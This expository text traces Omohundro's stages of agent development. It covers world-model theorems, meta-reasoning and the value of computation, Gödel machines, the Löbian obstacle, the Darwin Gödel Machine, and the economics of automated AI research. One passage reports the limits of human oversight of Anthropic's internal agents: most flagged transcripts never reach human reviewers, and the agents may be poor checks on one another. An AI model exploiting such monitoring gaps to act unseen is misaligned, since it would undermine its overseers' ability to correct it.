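The result means that how an agent was built is a poor guide to its stage in Omohundro's sequence. Judged by its design, the Sokoban agent belongs with the simple learners, but its internal activity looks like deliberation. Its training rewarded only solving the puzzles, and planning seems to have been a good way to solve them with the computation available.

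### World models in general agents

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, asked whether an agent could be competent at many tasks without learning how its world works, a question that also bears on the dispute between Brooks and Kirsh. They proved that under certain assumptions it could not. Their theorem covers goals that consist of several subgoals in order, or of a choice between such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have the goal of either completing a series of repairs or finding an engineer and reporting the fault. The assumptions are:

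- The world has a finite number of states, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other.
- The probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes.
- The agent observes the full state, has at least two actions and doesn't choose at random.
- For every goal with up to n subgoals in a row, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

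The last condition limits the agent's failure rate, δ (delta), but doesn't require it to be perfect. Now let P be the true probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. Richens and colleagues showed that an observer who knows only which actions the agent chooses for different goals can calculate an estimate P̂ whose error satisfies

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

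For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.105 when n is 51 and 0.033 when n is 501. Agents that succeed more often or manage longer goals must therefore contain more accurate information. The guarantee is weak for rare events. If P is 0.01 and n is 51, the error can be as large as 0.021, more than twice the probability.

In the proof, an observer learns what an agent expects from the choices it makes. Suppose a sticky door opens on 30% of pushes, and the agent always makes the best choice. It can meet its goal either by turning left and then having the door open at most r times in ten pushes, or by turning right and then having it open more than r times. Its first turn shows which outcome it considers more likely. For r = 2 it turns right, because the chance of more than two openings is 62%. For r = 3 it turns left, because the chance of at most three is 65%. The observer can infer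 from this switch that the door's probability of opening is between about 0.26 and 0.35. With 100 pushes, a switch between r = 29 and r = 30 would narrow the range to between 0.296 and 0.306.

The theorem doesn't apply to an agent whose goals all concern only what happens immediately after its next action. Such an agent can act perfectly without containing such a model, because it only needs to know which action is most likely to work. An agent choosing between two levers makes the same choice whether they succeed 90% and 80% of the time or 20% and 10%, so its choice reveals neither probability. The theorem also doesn't apply to an agent with only one goal, such as the nine-response system that always heads for the center of its grid.

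Richens and colleagues also tried to recover a model from agents in a random world with 20 states and five actions. Each agent failed completely at some goals, so it didn't meet the theorem's conditions. The recovered models were still fairly accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

The original theorem leaves out agents that act at random or can't fully observe their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to both kinds of agent, provided the failure rate is below one half. The paper also shows that goals with only two alternative sequences are enough for agents that don't choose at random.

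The extension to partly hidden worlds is less useful than it sounds. It defines goals by the true state of the world, so an agent can achieve one without knowing it. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, the agent might not need to know the hidden world. The proof also gives the agent unlimited time, so moving at random is a perfect way to pursue the goals. Cifuentes notes that the result might not hold if delay were penalized.

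Even the original theorem doesn't show that an agent deliberates. Richens and colleagues point out that it proves a model exists in the agent's policy, but not that the agent uses it to plan. A table that listed the best action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem's conditions, and an observer could recover a model from it, although using the table would involve no prediction.

Such a table soon becomes too large for any agent to store. In the world with 20 states and five actions, there are more than 10^600 goals with ten subgoals and two alternatives, even before counting histories. A model of the same world needs only 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 probabilities. An agent with limited memory that has to handle most of these goals must therefore work out some answers when it needs them. This supports Omohundro's view that deliberation becomes worthwhile as the demands on an agent grow,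 although a trained network can still store approximate answers for the most common situations.

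## Reasoning about one's own reasoning

An agent that deliberates also has to decide how long to deliberate. AlphaZero's scoring formula determines which move to simulate next, but not when to stop simulating and play. Meta-reasoning deals with such questions by treating each computation as an action that uses time or energy and may lead to a better choice.

### What a computation is worth

Suppose an agent has to choose between options A and B. A is worth 10. B is worth 15 with probability 0.2 and 7.5 otherwise, or 9 on average, so without further thought the agent should take A. If it works out B's exact value first, it will switch to B one time in five and keep A the rest of the time. The expected result is then

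$$0.2\times15+0.8\times10=11.$$

The computation raises the expected result from 10 to 11, so it is worth performing only if it costs less than 1.

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave a general definition of the value of a computation in 1991. *Learning to select computations* (2017) presents it as the expected improvement in the decision if the agent performs the computation and then continues in the best way, minus a penalty for all the computing involved.

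The improvement comes entirely from cases in which the agent changes its mind. The table keeps B as it is and varies A.

| Value of A | Choice without thinking | Expected result without thinking | Expected result after finding B's value | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | B | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 8 | B | 9 | 9.4 | 0.4 |
| 9 | either | 9 | 10.2 | 1.2 |
| 10 | A | 10 | 11 | 1.0 |
| 14 | A | 14 | 14.2 | 0.2 |
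| 16 | A | 16 | 16 | 0 |

The agent is equally uncertain about B in every row, but the gain is largest when the two options look equally good. If finding B's value lowers the agent's utility by 0.5, the agent should do it when A is worth between about 8.1 and 12.5, and otherwise act at once.

*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces the idea to the 1960s, when economists and statisticians were working out the value of information and I. J. Good proposed using that value to control search in chess. Unlike ordinary information, the result of a computation already follows from what the agent knows, so an agent with unlimited computing power would gain nothing from it.

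### Stopping too early

Calculating the value of a computation exactly means considering everything the agent might compute afterward. A common shortcut is to judge each computation as if it were the last, but that can make useful computations look worthless.

Suppose a safe option is worth 0.7. The other option is worth 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and the agent considers every probability of success from 0 to 1 equally likely. The agent can simulate the uncertain option as often as it likes, but each simulation subtracts 0.005 from its payoff. It updates its estimate by the same rule as for the bandit's levers.

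One successful simulation raises the estimate from 0.5 to 0.67, which is still below 0.7. No single simulation can change the choice, so an agent that looks only one step ahead takes the safe option immediately. But two successes in a row, which have a probability of one third, raise the estimate to 0.75. An agent that simulates once, and again only after a success, gains an average of 0.05 ÷ 3 = 0.0167. Subtracting 0.0075 for the 1.5 simulations it runs on average leaves a net gain of about 0.009.

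Hay and colleagues prove that whenever this shortcut recommends more computing, the best possible policy would compute too, so it can err only by stopping too early. Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, called the single-step assumption "untenable in general" but used it anyway in an Othello program. The program soundly beat an alpha-beta search with the same evaluation function while examining significantly fewer positions. In these games, a flawed estimate of where to search was evidently better than a fixed search order.

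### Choosing computations as a decision problem

Hay and colleagues treat the choice of computations as a sequence of decisions like any other. The state is the list of results so far. At each step the agent either performs another computation, which costs c, or stops and takes the option with the highest estimated utility. A policy for computing is then worth

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-cN+\max_i\mu_i\right],$$

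where N is the number of computations before the agent stops and μ_i is its final estimate for option i.

From this they derive that the expected number of computations under the best policy is at most the value of full knowledge divided by c. In the case of A and B, full knowledge is worth 1, so if c were 0.1, the agent should perform at most ten computations on average.

In a single decision, however, the best policy may compute for much longer than its average. In one of their examples, a safe option is worth one half, and a risky one succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, with both rates equally likely. If each simulation reduces the payoff by 0.005, the best rule is to keep simulating until successes and failures differ by two. This takes 3.6 simulations on average, but about one decision in 3,300 needs more than 20, and there is no fixed maximum.

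If the agent instead starts by treating every probability of success as equally likely, the number of simulations worth running has an upper limit, because each new result changes the estimate less than the one before. When the safe option is worth 0.5 and each simulation subtracts 0.01 from the payoff, Hay and colleagues' formula gives a maximum of 22 simulations. If each simulation subtracts 0.001, the maximum is 247.

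A popular form of Monte Carlo tree search chooses its simulations with a rule designed for bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses a lever to pull. Hay and colleagues argue that choosing simulations is a different problem. Pulling a bad lever loses money, while simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one. A search that follows a bandit rule therefore simulates unpromising moves too rarely. The rule also doesn't determine when to stop simulating, because in a bandit problem the pulls are assumed to continue.

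The Gittins index does not carry over either. In another of their examples, the first option is worth −1.5 or 1.5 and the second is worth 0.25 or 1.75, each with equal probability, and the agent can check either one for 0.2. If there is also a third option known to be worth 0, the agent should begin by checking the first, for a net gain of 0.05, against 0.01 for beginning with the second. If the third option is worth 1, it should begin with the second, for a net gain of 0.20 against 0.14. An index rates each option separately, so it can't reverse the order of the first two when the value of the third changes.

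A practical version for Go, on a 9 × 9 board, used a simple formula to estimate an upper limit on the value of one more simulation. The program stopped when that limit fell below one in a million and saved the unused simulations for later moves. With a basic allowance of 10,000 simulations per move, it won up to 64% of games against the standard bandit rule in the same Go engine, playing 1,000 games at each setting. Its advantage was smaller with much lower or higher allowances. The program also chose its simulations differently at the first move of the search, so the 64% measures more than the benefit of stopping well.

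### The regress

Meta-reasoning takes time too, so perhaps the agent should first decide whether to do it, but that decision also takes time. In *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, Thorstad (2022) illustrates this regress with a person saving for retirement. The basic problem, D0, is how much to save. D1 adds the choice of how to deliberate about saving, D2 adds the choice of how to select a way of deliberating, and the argument gives no reason to stop at any level.

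Some theorists have tried to solve the whole hierarchy at once. The economist Barton Lipman showed that the problems converge to a limit that includes every level, though usually only after uncountably many steps. Philippe Mongin found that a solution exists only if the deliberation gives the same action in every situation, which would return the agent to Omohundro's first stage. Thorstad objects that real, limited agents don't face problems like these. He argues that the effort each added level takes rises rapidly, while its benefit soon diminishes.

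The earlier table can illustrate how the benefit diminishes. Suppose A is worth 10 in half of an agent's decisions and 14 in the other half, and finding B's value subtracts 0.6 from the result. An agent that always thinks gains 0.6 on average but loses the same amount to thinking, so it does no better than one that never thinks. Thinking only when A is worth 10 would net 0.2 per decision. If a quick check that distinguishes the two cases subtracts 0.05, the agent keeps 0.15. A further level, deciding whether to make the check, could add at most another 0.05, even if it were perfect and subtracted nothing.

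Exact meta-reasoning can also be harder than the problem it is meant to help solve. Conitzer and Sandholm prove in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* that choosing which options to investigate is NP-hard even when evaluating each option is extremely simple. In Hay and colleagues' model with one safe and one uncertain option, the time needed to calculate the best policy grows with 1/c², where c is the penalty for each computation. Reducing the penalty tenfold therefore makes the policy take about a hundred times longer to calculate.

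The usual answer is to put a rule that takes little computation at the top level and not deliberate about it. Icard notes that designers can hard-wire the choice between thinking and acting, and that if an agent would end up choosing a certain program anyway, it does better to run that program directly. According to *Metareasoning for Concurrent Planning and Execution*, most search algorithms that have to act while planning already work this way. One always commits to a single action before searching again, while others commit to the whole path they have found. The Go program's stopping threshold is another such rule, a constant its designers chose by trying several values.

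A quick rule for deciding when to check one's reasoning will sometimes be wrong. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, when it costs 5, because they use a shortcut without checking it. Thorstad points out that an agent can catch every bad shortcut only by overriding all of them, which loses the time that good shortcuts save. People also tend to avoid the mistake when the numbers are different, so the puzzle is weak evidence that their rule for when to check is bad.

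### How chess players spend their time

People may follow such rules without calculating whether more thinking is worthwhile, but they should still think longer when thinking helps more. Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025) tested this prediction in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, using more than 12 million games from Lichess, a website that records how long players take over each move.

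One study measured the benefit of thinking in a chess position by running the Stockfish engine twice, once looking one move ahead and once looking 15 moves ahead, and comparing the quality of the moves it chose. The benefit is large if the deeper search finds a much better move, and small if both searches lead to equally good moves.

Players took longer on average in positions where the measured benefit was greater, and the relationship was stronger among better players. However, a player can't know what a deep search will find before doing it. When Russek and colleagues revised the measure to use only information available to the player at the time, it matched thinking times more closely. They also measured the disadvantage of using up clock time, and a simple model that included it reproduced the pattern, though only qualitatively.

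This is good evidence that experts in a demanding task think longer when thinking helps more, but weaker evidence of why they do. Positions in which a deep search changes the best move may also be confusing, and confusion could slow players down even if they had no sense of the benefit. Stockfish is also an imperfect substitute for a human mind, since it predicts only 35% to 40% of human moves. Russek and colleagues report that their results held up under several other ways of measuring the benefit.

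In *Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning*, Callaway, van Opheusden and colleagues (2022) used mouse tracking to study how people planned in a laboratory task. They defined the best strategy as the one with the highest expected utility after subtracting a penalty for every mental operation. This strategy broadly matched people's planning, and matched it better than any single heuristic did, but people deviated from it in systematic ways. Callaway and colleagues suggest that mental limits missing from their model might explain the deviations.

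### When more thinking makes answers worse

In Hay and colleagues' model, the only reason to stop computing is that each computation carries a penalty. An extra computation never lowers the expected quality of the final choice, because the agent interprets every result correctly and can keep its original choice if the result gives no reason to change it.

A language model that writes out intermediate steps before answering, often called a reasoning model, has no such guarantee. A later step may replace a correct answer with a wrong one. If this happens often enough, longer reasoning lowers accuracy even with unlimited computing time, an effect known as overthinking.

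Suppose each round of reconsideration corrects a wrong answer with probability 0.3 and makes a correct answer wrong with probability 0.1.

| Rounds | Accuracy on easy questions | Accuracy on hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 40% |
| 1 | 84% | 54% |
| 2 | 80% | 62% |
| 5 | 76% | 72% |
| Many | 75% | 75% |

Reconsidering an answer improves accuracy on hard questions but reduces it on easy ones. If half the questions are easy, a system that never reconsiders gets 65% right and one that always reconsiders for five rounds gets 74%. A system that used five rounds only on hard questions would get 81%. Even if it misjudged the difficulty of one question in five, it would still get about 77%.

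Extra computation improved the Sokoban agent's plans, but in Sandmann and colleagues' chess networks the last layer often discarded a winning move. Whether extra computation helps therefore depends on what the system does with it, and its designers have to measure this for each kind of task.

Even the drawbacks of reasoning are harder to define for systems that act as they think. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) applies Russell and Wefald's approach to agents that operate graphical interfaces, and requires the benefits of reasoning, using tools, gathering evidence and checking outcomes to justify the delay they cause. A tool may return information and click buttons in the same step. The standard theory assumes that computations have no effect on the world, so applying it to such a step would leave out any harm the clicks might do.

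### Does meta-reasoning need deliberation first?

Omohundro places meta-reasoning after deliberation and says it becomes worthwhile when an agent has still more computing power and a long enough lifetime. In his account, the agent models parts of its own reasoning and optimizes them. Simple stopping rules in systems with little computing power are a useful test of this order, because they control computation without a model of the system's own reasoning.

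Russell and Subramanian's mail sorter has no model of the world. Its one-second network reads 59% of zip codes correctly, and its four-second network reads 97%. If the fast network's confidence score showed exactly which of its readings were correct, which is a generous assumption, the sorter could stop after one second on 59% of letters and run the slow network only on the rest. It would take 1 + 0.41 × 4 = 2.64 seconds on average and read at least 97% correctly. With the earlier penalty of 0.05 per second, it would score about 0.84, compared with 0.78 for the best single network.

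Control over computation can therefore be useful well before deliberation is. It is also hard to see how deliberation could come first, since a search that could always look further needs a stopping rule, even if that rule is only a fixed depth.

Omohundro could reply that a confidence threshold isn't reasoning. Icard similarly uses "metareasoning" only for control that uses representations of the agent's own mental processes. The proposed order is more plausible under that definition. A sorter with two networks has little to reason about, while an agent that can search, recall episodes or build models has many ways to use its time, and a single threshold may not suit them all. But a more complex agent doesn't always need a more complex rule. Icard reports that very simple rules for when to reconsider a plan can be optimal in toy environments.

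The condition about long lifetimes makes sense for an agent that has to learn its own rule. If learning to make the quick check in the earlier example loses the agent 30 units of utility, and the check then gains 0.15 per decision, the agent needs 200 decisions to make up the loss. When the shaper supplies the rule, the agent's lifetime matters much less. Setting the Go program's threshold took thousands of test games, but a copy that plays only one game still gets the full benefit.

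## Self-improving systems

A self-improving system would set its own rules, such as the Go program's stopping threshold, and could then replace its search procedure and eventually its whole design. Omohundro reserves the term for systems that can model every aspect of their behavior and completely redesign themselves. He considers such self-improvement the most refined form of meta-reasoning.

### Parameters, programs and successors

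A navigation program could improve itself in at least three ways. It could update its parameters, for example by revising its estimate of the travel time on Freeway 101. It could rewrite its program, perhaps replacing its averaging rule with one that gives recent trips more weight. Or it could design a successor, a new program that might run on different hardware while the old one keeps working.

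The first two can be hard to tell apart. The Sokoban agent acquired something like planning through parameter updates alone, without any change to its code. A program that revises an estimate can check it on the next trip, but a program that creates a more capable successor can't expect to predict every decision the successor will make. If it could, it would hardly need a successor, so it has to trust the successor for more general reasons.

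### A machine that proves its rewrites

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a system that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. The system is named after Kurt Gödel, the logician who constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves.

1. It starts with an ordinary policy for dealing with its environment, such as a standard learning algorithm, and a program that searches for proofs.
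2. The proof searcher has a list of axioms. They describe the hardware, the machine's own initial code, the rewards, the time that each operation takes, and whatever the designer knows about the environment.
3. The searcher generates candidate rewrites together with attempted proofs about them.
4. It looks for a proof that making a particular rewrite now gives higher expected utility than leaving the program as it is.
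5. When it finds one, the machine makes the rewrite, which can replace any of its software, including the proof searcher.

The utility in step 4 is the expected total of all rewards from now until the end of the machine's life at time T:

$$u=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\tau=\text{now}}^{T}r(\tau)\right]$$

Suppose the current policy earns 1 per time step. A rewrite would take five steps to install, during which the machine would earn nothing, and would then earn 1.5 per step. With 100 steps left, the rewrite earns 95 × 1.5 = 142.5 in total, against 100 for the current policy. With ten steps left, it earns only 7.5, against 10. The two totals are equal when 15 steps are left.

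Even with 100 steps left, this rewrite may not be the best choice. Suppose it would discard the proof searcher, which would otherwise take ten more steps to find a different rewrite that earns 2 per step and also takes five steps to install. Waiting then earns 10 + 85 × 2 = 180. "Leaving the program as it is" includes everything the unchanged program would do later, so the machine can't prove that the first rewrite is better and keeps searching. This is why Schmidhuber can call the rewrites globally optimal, given the machine's resources and its initial way of searching for proofs.

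The guarantee depends on the axioms. If they misdescribe the environment, the machine can prove that a harmful rewrite is beneficial. The machine must also ignore any improvement whose value it can't prove, either because no proof exists or because it lacks the time or memory to find one. Schmidhuber replies that if no proof exists, humans can't do much either. But engineers regularly improve programs by testing them, without proving that the changes are beneficial.

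### Trusting a successor that uses the same proofs

Sharing axioms with a successor may not be enough for an agent to trust it. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same T. The successor will take an action only if T proves the action safe, so the original agent would like to conclude that whatever the successor does will be safe.

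That conclusion requires a further step, from "T proves that this action is safe" to "this action is safe". The agent needs the step for actions it hasn't examined, and it has to make the step inside T. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 shows when this is possible. With □P standing for "T proves P" and ⊢ for "proves",

$$\text{if}\quad T\vdash(\Box P\rightarrow P),\quad\text{then}\quad T\vdash P.$$

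T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only when it can already prove P. If T proves this statement and we add the assumption that P is false, the enlarged system can prove that T doesn't prove P, which amounts to proving its own consistency. Gödel had shown that a consistent system of this kind can't do that, so the enlarged system must be contradictory, which means that T already proves P.

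An agent that could trust all of T's proofs in advance could therefore prove everything, including that 0 = 1. This problem is called the Löbian obstacle. The agent can still approve a successor if it checks each of the successor's possible actions itself, but then the successor saves the agent no reasoning.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied the problem in 2013 under the name "tiling agents", meaning agents whose properties carry over to their successors as a pattern repeats across tiles. One partial remedy is to give each successor a slightly weaker system. A stronger system can prove that a weaker one is reliable, so an agent using system 10 can trust a successor using system 9, which can trust one using system 8. But the sequence runs out after ten successors, and each can prove less than the one before.

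Another remedy is to give up certainty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Suppose the current agent is worth 100, and a successor would be worth 110 if its reasoning is sound and 0 if it isn't. Building the successor is worthwhile if the chance that its reasoning is sound exceeds 91%, and no proof is necessary. Armstrong didn't show that such agents would preserve their properties, but *Understanding Trust* sketches basic results of this kind for several agents that maximize expected utility.

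The obstacle seems to affect the Gödel machine too. If a rewritten version will make further rewrites using the same axioms, the original can't assume that whatever the new version proves is true. The original may still be able to approve simpler changes, such as a faster subroutine that gives the same answers.

### Testing changes instead of proving them

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that, in practice, nobody can prove whether a change to a modern AI system will help. A new testing tool, for example, may help one coding agent and confuse another. Their system therefore replaces proof with experiment: it makes the change and measures the result.

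The system starts with a single coding agent, a Python program that lets a language model run commands and edit files. In each round, it picks an agent from an archive of all the working agents so far. That agent examines records of its own test results, proposes a new feature, and writes the feature into a copy of its code. The system then gives the copy a coding test. If the copy runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

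The system is more likely to select agents with high scores and few offspring. In a simplified version of the rule, each agent's chance of selection would be proportional to its score divided by one plus its number of offspring. An agent that solves 40% of tasks and has three offspring would get a weight of 0.10, while one that solves 30% and has none would get 0.30. A mediocre agent can therefore still be selected and lead to a good one several generations later.

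Each run produced 80 new agents. The table gives results for the first agent and the best one found.

| Test | First agent | Best agent found | Model that wrote the changes | Model that took the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o3-mini |

SWE-bench consists of changes to existing Python projects, and Polyglot covers several programming languages. The successful agents had better tools for editing files, better ways of handling long inputs, and a procedure for reviewing proposed solutions. The loop was only partly self-improving, because the language models and the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive didn't change.

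Testing was a large part of the expense. The version of SWE-bench that Zhang and colleagues used has 500 tasks, so testing every new agent on all of them would have taken 40,000 attempts. They first tested each agent on ten tasks, which took 800 attempts, and then tested the stronger agents on more.

Choosing the best of many agents by their scores exaggerates the improvement, because the top scorer was probably lucky, but luck can't explain most of the improvement here. If 80 agents each had a true success rate of 20% and took a test of 200 tasks, the best would typically score about 27%. Zhang and colleagues also tried a version in which the first agent made all the changes, and another that kept only the latest agent instead of an archive. The full system outperformed both, so self-modification and the archive each seem to have contributed.

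It is less clear that the agents became better at improving themselves. Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent with a higher coding score will also be better at changing its own code. This is plausible on SWE-bench, where the same model solves the coding tasks and changes the agent's code. But on Polyglot, one model solves the tasks and a different model changes the code, so the score measures how well the code works with the first model.

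Other systems address some of these limitations. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search using the results of all of an agent's descendants. These results measure more directly whether an agent produces good successors. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Gödel Agent and Hyperagents also make the procedure for modifying code editable.

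### When a rewrite can help

A system that already takes the fully rational action can't become more rational by rewriting itself. A program that plays perfect tic-tac-toe can become faster or smaller, but it can't play better, and the definition of full rationality ignores how much time or memory a program uses. Omohundro expects agents to want to improve themselves because better programs help with almost any goal, but this applies only to agents that can still improve.

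A similar argument applies to limited systems. If a machine rewrites its code within a fixed memory, the code is part of the machine's internal state. The entire process, including the rewrites, is one finite automaton, and it already belongs to the class C from which the shaper chooses. A fully rational shaper would have compared it with all the others in C, and would install a self-rewriting automaton if it were the best. The ability to rewrite code wouldn't add any automaton to C.

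Omohundro's example of deliberation shows that such an automaton can be the best choice. The agent that might be in any of a hundred environments rewrites itself when it replaces its models with a single table, although Omohundro doesn't introduce self-improvement until two stages later.

Self-improvement also matters when the original designer fell short or when the available computation changes. The mail sorter illustrates the second case. With a penalty of 0.05 per second, its best single network takes three seconds and scores 0.78. On a machine four times as fast, the same network takes 0.75 seconds and scores 0.90. A sorter that could switch to the network that took five seconds on the old machine would score 0.93, a gain of 0.03 over keeping the network that was best on that machine.

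The Darwin Gödel Machine illustrates the first case. Zhang and colleagues started with a simple agent that had only two tools, so that any improvement would be easy to see. The 30-point gain on SWE-bench therefore partly measures how much they had left out. A similar system that started with a carefully engineered agent might gain much less.

The usefulness of self-improvement therefore depends at least as much on the shaper's shortcomings as on the agent's resources. Omohundro's placement makes more sense under his strict definition, since a system that models every aspect of itself needs a lot of memory and time. The sorter needs neither, and the Darwin Gödel Machine improves mostly by trial and error.

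### How much AI research is automated

AI developers now use their own systems to build new ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and says that the company hasn't reached that point.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its research and development its Claude models perform. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale, developed by the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Anthropic put 26% of the work at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5.

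These are the company's own figures, based on Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. The index also doesn't measure speed. If 26% of the working time disappeared and nothing else changed, research would be only 1.35 times as fast.

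Anthropic's statements about speed are harder to compare. In a survey for one model's system card (a report that accompanies a release), staff who responded estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) says the company's August 2026 Risk Report describes its research as significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Both could be true. If half of a project's time is staff work and half is waiting for experiments, making the staff four times as fast makes the project only 1.6 times as fast.

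Independent evidence is more limited. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, assessed Anthropic's February report in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. It doubts that staff surveys give well-calibrated answers and objects that research could speed up substantially before it is fully automated. The review covers models only up to Claude Opus 4.6.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects other outside studies. One found that AI tools from early 2025 made experienced software developers less productive. In a survey published in May 2026, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Those figures come from outside Anthropic but are still self-reported. A third study described four attempts at autonomous AI research and found weaknesses both in choosing what to do and in carrying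 it out.

### Is the feedback strong enough?

Even full automation of research wouldn't guarantee that progress keeps accelerating, because new ideas may become harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would speed up by itself, without any growth in outside inputs such as researchers and computing. Their condition is

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R}\times\varepsilon_{R,C}\times\varepsilon_{C,A}>1.$$

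The first factor is the return on research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computing it takes to train a model of a given ability. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, which gives a return of 1.

The last factor is how much a gain in efficiency improves the models. Cunningham and colleagues measure ability by the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many tests. They estimate this factor at 6.5, so doubling efficiency would add about 4.5 points. The middle factor, the proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point, must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

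To estimate the actual increase, Cunningham and colleagues use the fourfold gain from Anthropic's staff survey. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above the model Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI tools had no clear benefit for engineers, so a fourfold gain works out to about 9% per point. The three factors then multiply to 0.56, so a 10% gain in efficiency would lead to a further gain of about 5.5%, then 3.1%, and so on until the effect died out. The researchers think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A twofold gain would mean an increase of about 4% per point.

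The conclusion that feedback is too weak depends heavily on the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows, and choosing a different one changes the threshold considerably, even if the other numbers stay fixed.

| Growth in algorithmic efficiency per year | Research gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 18% |
| 3 times | 15% |
| 10 times | 7% |

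With the highest estimate, 9% would be enough. But research effort has probably also grown faster recently, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI grew a hundredfold in six months.

The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the return to be rising. Suppose the first eight points multiplied researchers' productivity by 1.25 and the next eight multiplied it by 3.2. The total gain would still be fourfold, but the recent gain would be about 16% per point, near the threshold. So the calculation is weak evidence about the present, especially since it relies on one company's survey.

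Progress could also accelerate for a while and then stall. Suppose two steps in training a model each use half the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step eventually takes no computing, overall efficiency only doubles. The Darwin Gödel Machine may face a similar limit, since it improves its tools but not the language model that uses them.

### Improvement without a self-improving agent

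In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler offered an alternative to the self-improving agent. He expects general ability to come from a large collection of AI services, each performing a limited task. Within AI research, one service might propose designs for new models, another generate training data, and a third test the results, while people decide which products to use.

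This process can reinforce itself, because better services make it easier to develop the next ones. But no single service has to model itself, rewrite its own code or preserve its goals in a successor. The Löbian obstacle matters much less, since developers can test a new service before using it. In Omohundro's terms, the shaper stays outside the systems it shapes, and designs can keep improving without any system entering the self-improving stage.

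Anthropic's research in 2026 looks more like Drexler's picture than like a Gödel machine. About 30,000 agents worked at once on its most-used internal platform, mostly on tasks that people had set. But these agents presumably ran on a few closely related models, so they may share the same faults and be poor checks on one another. People also directly see little of what the agents do. Mint reports that automated monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts each week, of which only about 50 reach human reviewers.

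Drexler's alternative doesn't imply slow progress either. Cunningham and colleagues' condition depends on how strongly better AI speeds up research, and it is the same whether one agent or thousands of services do the work. Developers also have a reason to automate each step that still requires a person, since this would save time. Drexler argues that developers don't need a unified self-improving agent to get the benefits of automated research, but someone may still build one.

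## What full rationality would require

A fully rational agent, the last stage in Omohundro's sequence, needs a utility for every possible outcome, a prior that covers every possible history, and enough computation to combine the two before it has to act. By contrast, systems like Drexler's services only have to improve on earlier systems.

The utility function and the prior are enormous when written out as tables. In the earlier world with ten sensations, four actions and ten time steps, there are 10^10 sequences of sensations, and each needs a utility. The prior needs a probability for each of those sequences under each of about a million sequences of actions, or roughly 10^16 numbers. A short rule can replace either table, but it may leave out things that matter. For example, a rule that sets utility to minus the minutes on the road can compare any two trips, but it ranks a 40-minute trip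 with a collision above a 45-minute trip without one. A rule may also leave some comparisons open, and Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, points out that preferences with gaps or cycles don't support choosing a most preferred outcome.

### AIXI and the Solomonoff prior

Choosing a prior is especially hard when the designer doesn't know where the agent will operate. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes an agent called AIXI whose prior includes every computable environment. In each cycle, AIXI outputs an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. Its utility is the total reward, so whoever sets the rewards still has to decide what is desirable.

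The prior extends a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in the 1960s. Each candidate environment ν (nu) is a program that reads the agent's actions and produces its perceptions, possibly at random. If the shortest program for ν is K(ν) bits long, ν gets a weight of 2^(−K(ν)). The probability of perceptions e after actions a is then a weighted sum over all the candidates:

$$\xi(e\,\|\,a)=\sum_{\nu}2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(e\,\|\,a).$$

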